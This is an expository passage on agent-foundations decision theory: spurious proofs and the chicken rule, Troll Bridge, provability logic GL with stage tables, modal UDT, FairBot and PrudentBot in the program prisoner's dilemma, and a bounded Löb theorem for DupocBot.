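Another limitation is that the rule protects only the agent that follows it. Soares and Fallenstein apply a procedure of the same family to a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that this program doesn't return "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. The procedure may therefore name "Med" as the best choice. A theorem that the agent avoids some action can't mislead the procedure in this way when the agent is the procedure itself, because it acts on its own advice, whereas this program returns "Low" whatever the advice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program could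 have done, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

### Resetting a pointer to the agent

Another way to stop spurious proofs is to restrict them to what follows from an act, excluding inferences about the situation in which a sensible agent would do it. For example, a professor who found that he had slashed his own tyres would conclude that he must have had a good reason, perhaps that he needed an excuse to miss an event. But he can't infer from this what he would gain by slashing them today.

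To build this into a program, we can give the world an explicit pointer to the agent, which the agent may reset when it considers an action:

```
def U(actor):
    if actor() == 10: return 10
    if actor() == 5:  return 5
```

To evaluate taking the five, the agent makes a new program that returns 5 in this situation and otherwise behaves as before. With only one decision to make, this is the program that always returns 5. The agent then looks for proofs about U(always_5) and U(always_10), instead of proofs of statements that begin "if A() = 5". PA proves that U(always_5) = 5 and U(always_10) = 10. Neither statement has a premise about what the agent does, so neither can be vacuously true, and a consistent PA proves no other values. The order of the search therefore no longer matters, and even Demski and Garrabrant's program, which takes the five as soon as it finds a proof in favour of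 it, now takes the ten.

The standard criticism is that this is causal decision theory under another name. In that theory, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, an agent evaluates an action by cutting the links between the action and its causes, setting the action by hand, and working out what follows. This is called a causal intervention, and resetting the pointer has the same effect.

The cut gives the wrong answer when something else depends on the agent's program. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, if the pointer covers the choice but not the predictor's program A2(), the agent makes the mistake Nesov warned about, taking both boxes and getting $1,000. If the pointer covers both, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The method therefore works when someone has already found and marked every copy of the agent, which is a large part of what we wanted the agent to do.

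Soares and Fallenstein's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's action as fixed, with probability p of cooperation, expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects whatever p is, and so does the copy, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. Cooperation also does better on average against an imperfect copy. If the opponent matches the agent's action 90 per cent of the time, cooperating yields an average of 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

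Some decision theorists accept the causal answer and say that defection is rational even here. But an agent that follows causal decision theory would rewrite itself as a program that cooperates if it could do so before someone copied it. If its first chance came just after the copying, it would leave itself unchanged, because it would then treat the copy's choice as independent of its own.

A defender of the pointer can reply that reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance should count as the same thing, at least where others can read the agent's code. This reply doesn't cover opponents that look at how the agent reaches its decision. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if its own cooperation leads the agent to cooperate. The pointer method tests this opponent against a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Neither program responds to the opponent, so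 the opponent defects against both, and the agent concludes that it should defect too.

Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar simplification, in which an agent searches for proofs about other programs put in its own place. This would give correct evaluations in the worlds he studies, but he kept the self-referential statements because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. Slepnev gave a related answer to a reader who proposed imagining, within the proofs only, a small chance that a random program replaces the agent. He agreed that this solves Newcomb's problem if both calls to A() change together, but he thought that assumption was too strong and expected the method to fail if the calls change independently.

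### What would follow if a program returned something else

The same computation determines both calls. Ideally, a counterfactual would change the output of that computation and everything that depends on it. This is the idea behind the logical counterfactuals of updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares later used it in functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. Against an identical copy, such an agent compares a payoff of 2 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection, and cooperates.

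But the theory then needs an account of what would be true if a deterministic function returned something other than its one output, a question Soares and Fallenstein left open. One approach is to draw a diagram in which the agent's algorithm is a single node, and to change that node. Someone must then decide which parts of the world run the algorithm, including any that use a different programming language or scrambled code. Finding exact copies isn't enough, since an opponent might match the agent's choice only 80 per cent of the time, or might act on a rough model of the agent. Functional decision theory therefore gives definite advice when supplied with such a diagram, but it includes no general method for constructing one.

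The proof-based approach needs no diagram, because a proof can establish how the world depends on A(). However, the approach has to use "if ... then" as its counterfactual. The chicken rule stops these conditionals from being vacuous, but it does not make them correct counterfactuals.

According to PA, Slepnev's agent could take the five by comparing payoffs only if PA had proved a false payoff for one of the bills. Such a proof would already have triggered the chicken rule. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes the five, then PA proves that it doesn't. So when the agent compares taking the five with taking the ten, it is considering a case in which PA has proved something false. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because U() pays 5 for the five however the agent comes to take it.

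### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a world in which it does do harm. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through a stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being on the bridge when it explodes. Demski credits the result to Sam Eisenstat, and Eisenstat's *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* has a short agent program that fits the story:

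```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A() == cross implies U() == 10": return cross
    return stream
```

The program has no separate chicken rule, but it behaves as if it had one for crossing. If PA proved that the agent doesn't cross, PA would also prove, vacuously, that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross.

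Let L be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10". The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose that L has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.
3. PA then proves that crossing yields both 10 and −10, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent found a proof and acted on it. PA can check this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
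5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. This shows that if L has a proof, then L is true. That is, PA ⊢ □L → L.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ L.

If PA also proved that crossing yields 10, it would prove that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent would then cross, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, therefore, the agent finds no such proof and wades through the stream for a payoff of 0. The bridge is safe in that case, and a program that crosses without searching for a proof gets 10.

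Benson-Tilsen's guarantee doesn't apply here because he assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of each action, and PA can't prove that crossing yields 10. Demski finds the refusal to cross understandable, because an agent that acts only on proof can't know that its logic is consistent, and so can't know that the bridge is safe. But he objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. The agent reasons as though crossing could make PA inconsistent.

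Eisenstat designed the example against a different remedy for spurious proofs. Under this remedy, B would follow from A if "A implies B" has a short proof, since spurious statements would presumably have long proofs. *Counterfactual Induction* calls this one of the first attempts to define counterfactuals. But the proof of L is short. Eisenstat's post points out that if we limit the length of the proofs the agent searches, PA can also prove that crossing yields the good payoff, by running the agent, seeing that it doesn't cross, and using the false premise that it does. That proof must be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and crossed. The shorter proof therefore supports the wrong statement. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea with a different measure of distance between statements, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that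 as well.

### Is it a mistake to refuse?

One commenter on Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and I had better not cross. Another commenter defended the agent's apparent control over PA, arguing that if the agent does something its source code implies it won't do, PA really is inconsistent, and an agent that can't rule this out has no grounds for ignoring it. Demski did not find this absurd in principle, but he objected that the agent is certain the bridge will collapse and that, in a sense, its only reason for this belief is the belief itself.

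Demski compared this to a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she should leave the queen where it is. A commenter replied that if her skill varied from day to day, a foolish-looking move would be evidence of how well she would play the rest. Demski agreed, and conceded that the agent's reasoning would make sense if Troll Bridge were like that case. But he still rejected the inference when the move looks foolish only because she expects to play badly after making it.

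He therefore put more weight on a probabilistic version, in which the agent can take a calculated risk. This agent gives probability zero to anything that logic refutes. If crossing has probability zero, it crosses, and if not crossing has probability zero, it stays off the bridge. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and avoids the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero. Suppose the agent crosses even though it can prove that crossing yields −10. The expected payoff was −10 for crossing and 0 for staying off, so the agent must have crossed because crossing had probability zero, and the bridge explodes. As before, Löb's theorem turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10.

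The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, crossing would be worth the risk unless the probability of an explosion exceeded about 99.99999 per cent. Demski regards the refusal as an outright error, since the agent isn't weighing a risk at all. He adds that the agent need not know every logical truth, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. If the agent's search has a limit, that claim depends on a bounded form of Löb's theorem. He also argues that random exploration does not solve the problem if the troll counts it as another dumb reason to cross.

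Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action, is usually said to advise against smoking. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, and the agent treats its own action as evidence of inconsistency. One reader concluded that the agent uses a counterfactual that is right for an onlooker but wrong for the agent itself. An onlooker who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent is still deciding and should consider only what its step would cause. This reasoning would let the agent cross, but it is the causal view again and has the same trouble with copies.

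Others object to the problem itself. A reader called Stuart noted that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll to fit an agent that does something else in that case, and that it would be worrying anyway if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. Another commenter argued that a troll who punishes every crossing that is provably bad will defeat almost any agent, whatever counterfactuals it uses. Demski agreed that such a troll would show little, since it assumes that proofs are the right way to judge actions. He thinks the troll should use a standard for dumb reasons that supporters of the decision theory under test would accept. Some supporters of proof-based agents do not accept the troll's standard, and call the problem unfair.

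The charge of unfairness has some force against the probabilistic version, where the troll looks at why the agent crosses. It has much less against the PA version, where the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent. The agent's choice has no effect on PA's consistency, and every program that crosses gets the same payoff, which is 10 if PA is consistent. The agent's refusal is reasonable if it must have proof before it takes a risk, but its belief about what would happen on the bridge is still wrong. Demski doesn't conclude that we should simply drop the chicken rule, because the spurious proofs it prevents are much more common than trolls.

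## Provability logic: self-reference that can be computed

So far, each result about what an agent can prove has needed its own argument from Löb's theorem. Provability logic replaces these arguments with a calculation. It applies when an agent's action depends on the world only through what PA can prove about it. We can then find what the agent does by filling in a small table.

### The logic GL and its fixed points

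The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain variables, ⊥, the usual connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if ... then") and □, but no numbers or programs. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and two principles about provability:

- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ

The second is Löb's theorem written as a formula. There are two rules of inference: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ; and from φ, infer □φ.

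If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976: if PA proves all those sentences, GL proves the formula. GL therefore captures everything that PA can prove about provability in general. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem and describes it as the most fundamental result in the field.

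A definition of a sentence X in terms of itself, X ↔ F(X), is *modalised* if every occurrence of X in F(X) is inside a □. The definitions X ↔ □X and X ↔ ¬□X are modalised, but X ↔ X, which every sentence satisfies, and X ↔ ¬X, which no sentence satisfies, are not. Similarly, the machine that forecast its own answer had two correct answers to one question and none to the other.

Modalised definitions have neither problem. The modal fixed-point theorem, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use to analyse programs that read each other's source code, has two parts:

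- **Existence.** If F is modalised, some formula that does not mention X satisfies the definition, and GL proves that it does.
- **Uniqueness.** Any two sentences that provably satisfy the definition are provably equivalent.

We can prove uniqueness with Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves both X ↔ F(X) and Y ↔ F(Y), and let E be the sentence X ↔ Y. We now argue inside PA. If E has a proof, then any proof about X can be turned into a proof about Y, so every boxed sentence about X has the same truth value as the matching sentence about Y. F depends on its input only through boxed sentences, so F(X) and F(Y) agree, and therefore so do X and Y. Hence PA ⊢ □E → E, and PA ⊢ E follows by Löb's theorem.

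The theorem also covers an agent and a world that refer to each other. The world may use the agent's action directly, as U() does when it calls A(). The agent must refer to the world only inside a □, which it does because it searches for proofs about U() instead of running it. If we substitute the world's definition into the agent's, every reference to the agent's action ends up inside a □, so the action and the payoff are both well defined.

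### Evaluating a definition stage by stage

To find the solution, we work out the truth value of each sentence at stage 0, stage 1, stage 2 and so on. Connectives work as usual at each stage, and boxed sentences follow one rule:

**□φ is true at a stage if φ was true at every earlier stage.**

Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every boxed sentence is true there. X's value stops changing at some stage, and the value it keeps is its real truth value. X is provable in PA if it is true at every stage.

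Stage 0 represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything, because □⊥ is true there. At stage 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. We believe that neither situation is real, but PA can't rule out either one, so it can't prove a sentence that is false in either. Stronger systems can rule out the early stages. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For sentences built only from □, ⊥ and connectives, PA+n proves exactly those that are true at stage n and every later stage.

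The calculation always ends. A boxed sentence starts out true and, if it becomes false, stays false. If no boxed sentence changes from one stage to the next, none will change later. A definition with k different boxed sentences, counting those inside other boxes, therefore settles by stage k.

The first example is X ↔ □X, which has the same form as the program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1.

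| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □X | true | true | true | true |
| X | true | true | true | true |

X is true at every stage, so PA proves it, as Löb's theorem told us. The second example is Gödel's sentence, X ↔ ¬□X.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □X | true | false | false | false |
| X | false | true | true | true |

X is true from stage 1 on, so it is true. It is false at stage 0, so PA doesn't prove it. The sentence ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent, has the same value as X at every stage, so it is the solution without self-reference that the fixed-point theorem guarantees.

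The third example is the failing five-and-ten agent, without its limit on the length of proofs. It takes the five if PA proves P, the sentence that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. The agent also accepts two other pairs of payoffs, but the sentences stating them are contradictions here, and if PA proved a contradiction it would also prove P. At each stage we work down the column from □P to the action, the payoff and the truth value of P.

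| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □P | true | true | true | true |
| A() | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| U() | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P | true | true | true | true |

At stage 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes the five. This makes P true, since "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" now has a false premise. P therefore still counts as proved at stage 1, so the agent takes the five again, and the mistake repeats at every later stage.

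### Modal updateless decision theory

Slepnev's modal version of updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, searches in a different order:

```
def A():
    for u in payoffs:              # best first
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u":
                return a
    return actions[0]              # default
```

The agent looks for an action that provably leads to the best payoff. If it finds none, it tries the next best payoff, and so on. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that checks action 5 before action 10 first looks for a proof that taking the five yields 10, and then for a proof that taking the ten yields 10.

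| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □("five yields 10") | true | false | false | false |
| □("ten yields 10") | true | true | true | true |
| A() | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| U() | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At stage 0 both searches succeed, and the agent takes the five because it tries that action first. It gets 5, so "five yields 10" is false at stage 0 and no longer counts as proved at stage 1. The agent therefore takes the ten at stage 1 and every later stage.

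The failing agent took one action because of a misleading statement about the other, so its choice kept the statement true. Modal UDT takes the action that the statement is about, so if the statement is misleading, taking the action refutes it. PA can't prove that this agent takes the ten, because the agent doesn't take it at stage 0, but PA+1 can.

Newcomb's problem takes one more stage to settle. Suppose the agent's list of payoffs begins with 1,001,000, the total when both boxes are full, which no agent can get if the predictor is perfect. Action 1 is taking one box, and action 2 is taking both.

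| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □("1 yields 1,001,000") | true | false | false | false |
| □("2 yields 1,001,000") | true | true | false | false |
| □("1 yields 1,000,000") | true | true | true | true |
| A() | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| U() | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At stage 0 the agent does not take both boxes, so "2 yields 1,001,000" is vacuously true, and at stage 1 the agent takes both boxes. This refutes that statement too, and from stage 2 on the agent takes one box. Searching from the highest payoff down therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, as Benson-Tilsen's result about unattainable payoffs implies.

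### When modal UDT gets the best result

A decision problem is *extensional* if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. This is one way to formalise the idea of a fair problem. A problem is *provably extensional* if GL can prove that it is extensional. Any problem that refers to the agent's action only outside boxes is provably extensional.

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can do as well as possible on every such problem if it has a strong enough proof system. More exactly, for every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best available payoff when it searches for proofs in PA+φ, which is PA with φ as an extra axiom. The proof is short:

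1. Let φ state the true payoff of each action.
2. PA+φ then proves that some action a yields the best available payoff. The search will stop at that proof unless it stops earlier.
3. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof that action b yields payoff u. The agent takes b, so the premise of that statement is true. PA+φ proves only true sentences, so the agent really does get u.
4. The search runs from the best payoff down, so u is at least as good as what a yields, and the agent has the best available payoff either way.

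The result as stated may look like cheating, since someone has to give the agent the answer as an axiom. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* removes most of that worry. It first shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what payoff the rival gets. It then notes that a strong enough consistency axiom is sufficient, so no special axioms are needed. This is because everything in the problem settles by some stage n, and what happens before stage n doesn't affect what PA+n proves.

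Troll Bridge is a good illustration because the troll tests whether PA is inconsistent, which doesn't depend on the agent. The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent (□⊥) | true | false | false | false |
| □("crossing yields 10") | true | false | false | false |
| A() | cross | stream | stream | stream |
| U() | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

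The agent crosses only at stage 0, where the bridge explodes. "Crossing yields −10" is therefore true at every stage, at stage 0 because the agent crosses and gets −10, and at later stages because it doesn't cross. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 instead, the explosion at stage 0 no longer keeps it from crossing, so it crosses at every stage and gets 10 from stage 1 on. But if the troll is also changed to blow up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent, the agent again refuses to cross.

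The stronger system therefore has to be chosen after the problem. For any fixed modal decision theory, there is a provably extensional problem on which it fails. The LessWrong user drnickbone first described these "evil" problems in words, and Fallenstein expressed them in provability logic. An evil problem for modal UDT pays 5 to any agent that takes the action modal UDT would take in that same problem, and 10 to any agent that takes the other action. The problem is extensional because the payoff depends only on how the agent's action compares with a fixed sentence. The definition refers to itself, but the fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one solution.

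Modal UDT always takes the same action as itself, so it gets 5 whatever it does, and 10 is unattainable for it. The table follows the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem: action 1 at stage 0, action 2 at stage 1, and action 1 from then on. A program that always takes action 2 gets 10. Modal UDT would also get 10 on this problem if it searched in PA+2, which can prove that the original agent takes action 1, but the PA+2 version has its own evil problem.

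A defender of modal UDT can reply that the problem depends on a question slightly too hard for modal UDT's proof system, a limit its rivals don't face. If someone told the agent the prediction, it would do as well as they do. On this view, it lacks a fact but doesn't choose badly with the facts it has. The reply seems fair, but a defender who makes it concedes that no single modal decision theory is best on every extensional problem.

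The guarantee also fails for problems that aren't extensional. Suppose the ten-dollar bill pays 10 only if PA *proves* that the agent takes it. Modal UDT, trying the five first, takes the five at stage 0. PA therefore can't prove that the agent takes the ten, so the ten pays nothing and the agent ends up with the five. A program that always takes the ten gets 10. A stronger proof system doesn't help the agent, because every search still succeeds at stage 0. Trying the ten first does help, but the agent then fails a problem in which the other action pays only if PA proves that the agent takes it. Any modal decision theory has the same trouble, because every boxed sentence is true at stage 0, so the theory takes the same action there in every problem.

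*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers worlds that reward an action only if a stronger system, PA+M, proves that the agent takes it. With two actions and PA+100, an agent can succeed in both worlds by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. With more actions, whether one decision theory can succeed in all the worlds appears to depend on the number of actions and on M.

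### FairBot and PrudentBot

The same method applies when the world contains another agent. In the prisoner's dilemma between programs, each player reads the other's source code and then cooperates (C) or defects (D). As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Two simple players are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects.

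FairBot cooperates exactly if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

Barasz and colleagues call an agent *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only true sentences, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each player cooperates exactly when it can prove the other does. Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that they cooperate. The proof is clearer if we treat the players as two separate programs. Let C₁ be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and C₂ the sentence that the second cooperates with the first.

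1. From the two programs, PA ⊢ □C₂ → C₁ and PA ⊢ □C₁ → C₂.
2. A proof of "C₁ and C₂" yields a proof of each, so PA ⊢ □(C₁ ∧ C₂) → (□C₁ ∧ □C₂).
3. Together these give PA ⊢ □(C₁ ∧ C₂) → (C₁ ∧ C₂).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ C₁ ∧ C₂.

In the table, both sentences are true at stage 0 and stay true. The symmetry between cooperation and defection breaks because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate. Under the reverse rule, where an agent defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects, two such agents both defect by the same argument.

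The proof doesn't use the text of the programs, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different proof systems, provided that both include a common system in which the Löbian argument works. They would still cooperate if one used PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent and the other used PA+1. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that definitions by Slepnev and by James Payor, though written differently, are equivalent to this one. It raises the question of whether FairBot is the only agent of its kind that can't be exploited, cooperates with itself and consults no third party.

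FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues warn against seeing this as decent behaviour, because it is too tempting to treat these programs as people. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it won't, so it "cooperates" whatever the person does. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma against CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the person owes the virus cooperation in return.

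PrudentBot adds a second condition. It cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot:

[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D]).

The second box expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence if and only if PA proves that the sentence follows from the consistency of PA. The table shows what PrudentBot does against four opponents.

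| Opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 on | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | C | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C | 2 |
| DefectBot | C | D | D | 1 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | D | 3 |

CooperateBot meets the first condition but not the second, since it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, although the second condition does not fail until stage 2. Against FairBot, the second condition requires PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so from stage 1 on, and stage 0 doesn't matter for provability in PA+1, so the condition holds. That leaves only the first condition, and PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate by the same circular argument as two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

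The stronger system is essential. Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both conditions. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, where PA proves everything, so PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The modified PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from stage 1 on, and FairBot would defect in return from stage 2 on. The modified PrudentBot would also defect against a copy of itself, for the same reason.

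PrudentBot also needs to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues define a *modal agent* as one whose action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent plays against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. They prove that a modal agent with an empty list can't both establish mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's formula then has the same inputs for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with both.

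Two of the paper's authors wrote a computer program that works out such matches and used it to check the results. Berns's 2026 library *Formalized Agent Foundations* includes ModalAgents, which formalises these modal agents in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* names ModalAgents as its closest predecessor. Like GL, ModalAgents allows proofs of any length, so it has no measure of proof length. It also has no evaluator that runs the programs.

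### Why no modal agent is best

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to finding a modal agent that does best against everyone. If two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore rewards cooperation with DefectBot, which PrudentBot checks for and punishes.

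TrollBot is contrived, and Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet one naturally. Slow opponents, which they model with a family of agents called WaitFairBot, are a less artificial difficulty. Each WaitFairBot has a number K that sets how long it waits. It defects up to stage K, and cooperates after that only if its opponent has cooperated at every stage from K on. Suppose a modal agent defects against DefectBot and settles on doing so before stage K. WaitFairBot has behaved exactly like DefectBot up to that stage, so the agent defects at stage K too. WaitFairBot's condition then fails for good, and the two never cooperate. An agent can cope with slower opponents by using a stronger proof system, but for any fixed modal agent that defects against DefectBot, some value of K is too large. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a weaker standard of optimality would be worth having.

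### Source text, probability and time

Modal agents can't distinguish between two opponents that provably behave alike. This makes their cooperation robust, but it also means that GL can't describe a world that depends on anything else about an agent, such as the wording of its code or its running time. For example, JustBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. This is also FairBot's condition, so the two behave alike against everyone, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares source text can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with opponents whose text is FairBot's. JustBot then cooperates with the program, which defects against it.

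GL also cannot express "every agent" or "some agent". We might want an agent that cooperates with any provably unexploitable opponent, but being unexploitable is a condition on all the programs the opponent might meet, so it can't be written as a modal formula.

Provability logic also leaves out probability. A sentence is true or false at each stage, so an agent can't take a small risk or think that an opponent will probably cooperate. Barasz and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning among their open problems, and warn that once agents may randomise, they can also bargain over how to share the gains from cooperation. Even without randomness, some games have more than one good outcome that the players could agree on, and the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot don't determine which one they reach.

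□φ means that a proof of φ exists, however long it is. An agent that acts on whether □φ is true needs a halting oracle, which every player has in Arbital's *Modal combat*. With the stage method, we can calculate in a few steps what such agents would do, but the agents themselves can't run as written. Barasz and colleagues say that each agent in their paper has a version with a limited search, and that their theorems hold for those versions with the right parameters. FairBot's bounded counterpart is DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. We can't use GL to work out how long DupocBot's search has to be, because nothing in the logic refers to the length of a proof.

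## Proof search with a limited budget

Limiting FairBot's search to proofs of at most k characters gives DupocBot, a program that always halts. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies it alongside CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

```
def DupocBot(k, opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
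            "opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        return C
    return D

def CupodBot(k, opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
            "opponent defects against CupodBot(k)":
        return D
    return C
```

The limit on proof length matters even against DefectBot. CupodBot(10) cooperates with it because no useful proof fits into ten characters, while CupodBot(1,000,000,000) defects because a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, is more than enough. If the proof system proves only true sentences, DupocBot is unexploitable, like FairBot, and CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

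### Löb's theorem with lengths attached

For large k, DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself. This result is harder to see, because the program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that its copy cooperates. That proof would apparently have to show that the program finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on, which would exceed any limit. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the program would do, about 95 per cent expected the search to fail and the program to defect.

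Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters in S, the proof system that the agents use. The usual proof of Löb's theorem joins proofs together and checks them inside the system, and both steps make proofs longer. Critch found a version that keeps track of the lengths. In the case we need, it is:

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let p[k] be a statement about a number k. If S proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k above some threshold, then for every k above a second threshold, S proves p[k] in at most k characters.

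The general version replaces the budget k in the premise with a smaller one, f(k), where f is a computable, increasing function that outgrows lg k, the base-2 logarithm of k. The theorem needs four assumptions about S:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in roughly lg k characters, as binary notation does.
- A proof in S may introduce abbreviations for long expressions.
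- S can check its own proofs cheaply. If φ has a proof of length n, then S proves that such a proof exists, in a proof at most some constant times as long as n.

Let p[k] be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself. S can prove from the program's code that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k, so the theorem applies. To see why the theorem holds, let g be (lg k)², a much smaller budget than k for large k.

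1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula χ[k] for which S proves χ[k] ↔ (□_g χ[k] → p[k]), for every k.
2. Suppose χ[k] has a proof of at most g characters. Together with step 1, this gives a slightly longer proof of □_g χ[k] → p[k].
3. S can also check the proof of χ[k], which gives a proof of □_g χ[k]. Its length is at most a constant times g.
4. These two proofs together prove p[k]. For large k the combined proof has at most k characters, so □_g χ[k] → □ₖp[k].
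5. DupocBot's code gives □ₖp[k] → p[k]. Therefore □_g χ[k] → p[k], which is equivalent to χ[k] by step 1.
6. S can carry out steps 2 to 5 for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. To apply it to one particular k, we only have to write that number in, which adds some multiple of lg k characters. For large k the total is below (lg k)², so χ[k] really does have a proof of at most g characters.
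7. By steps 2 to 4, p[k] then has a proof of at most k characters. DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates.

The proof avoids the expected regress by covering all large k at once. It doesn't have to trace the program's search, so its length grows only with the number of digits in k, while the budget grows with k itself.

If we exchange cooperation and defection, the same argument shows that CupodBot(k) defects against itself for large k, although it seems the nicer program. Critch and colleagues think this may also apply to human institutions, and suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first switch from CupodBot's policy to DupocBot's.

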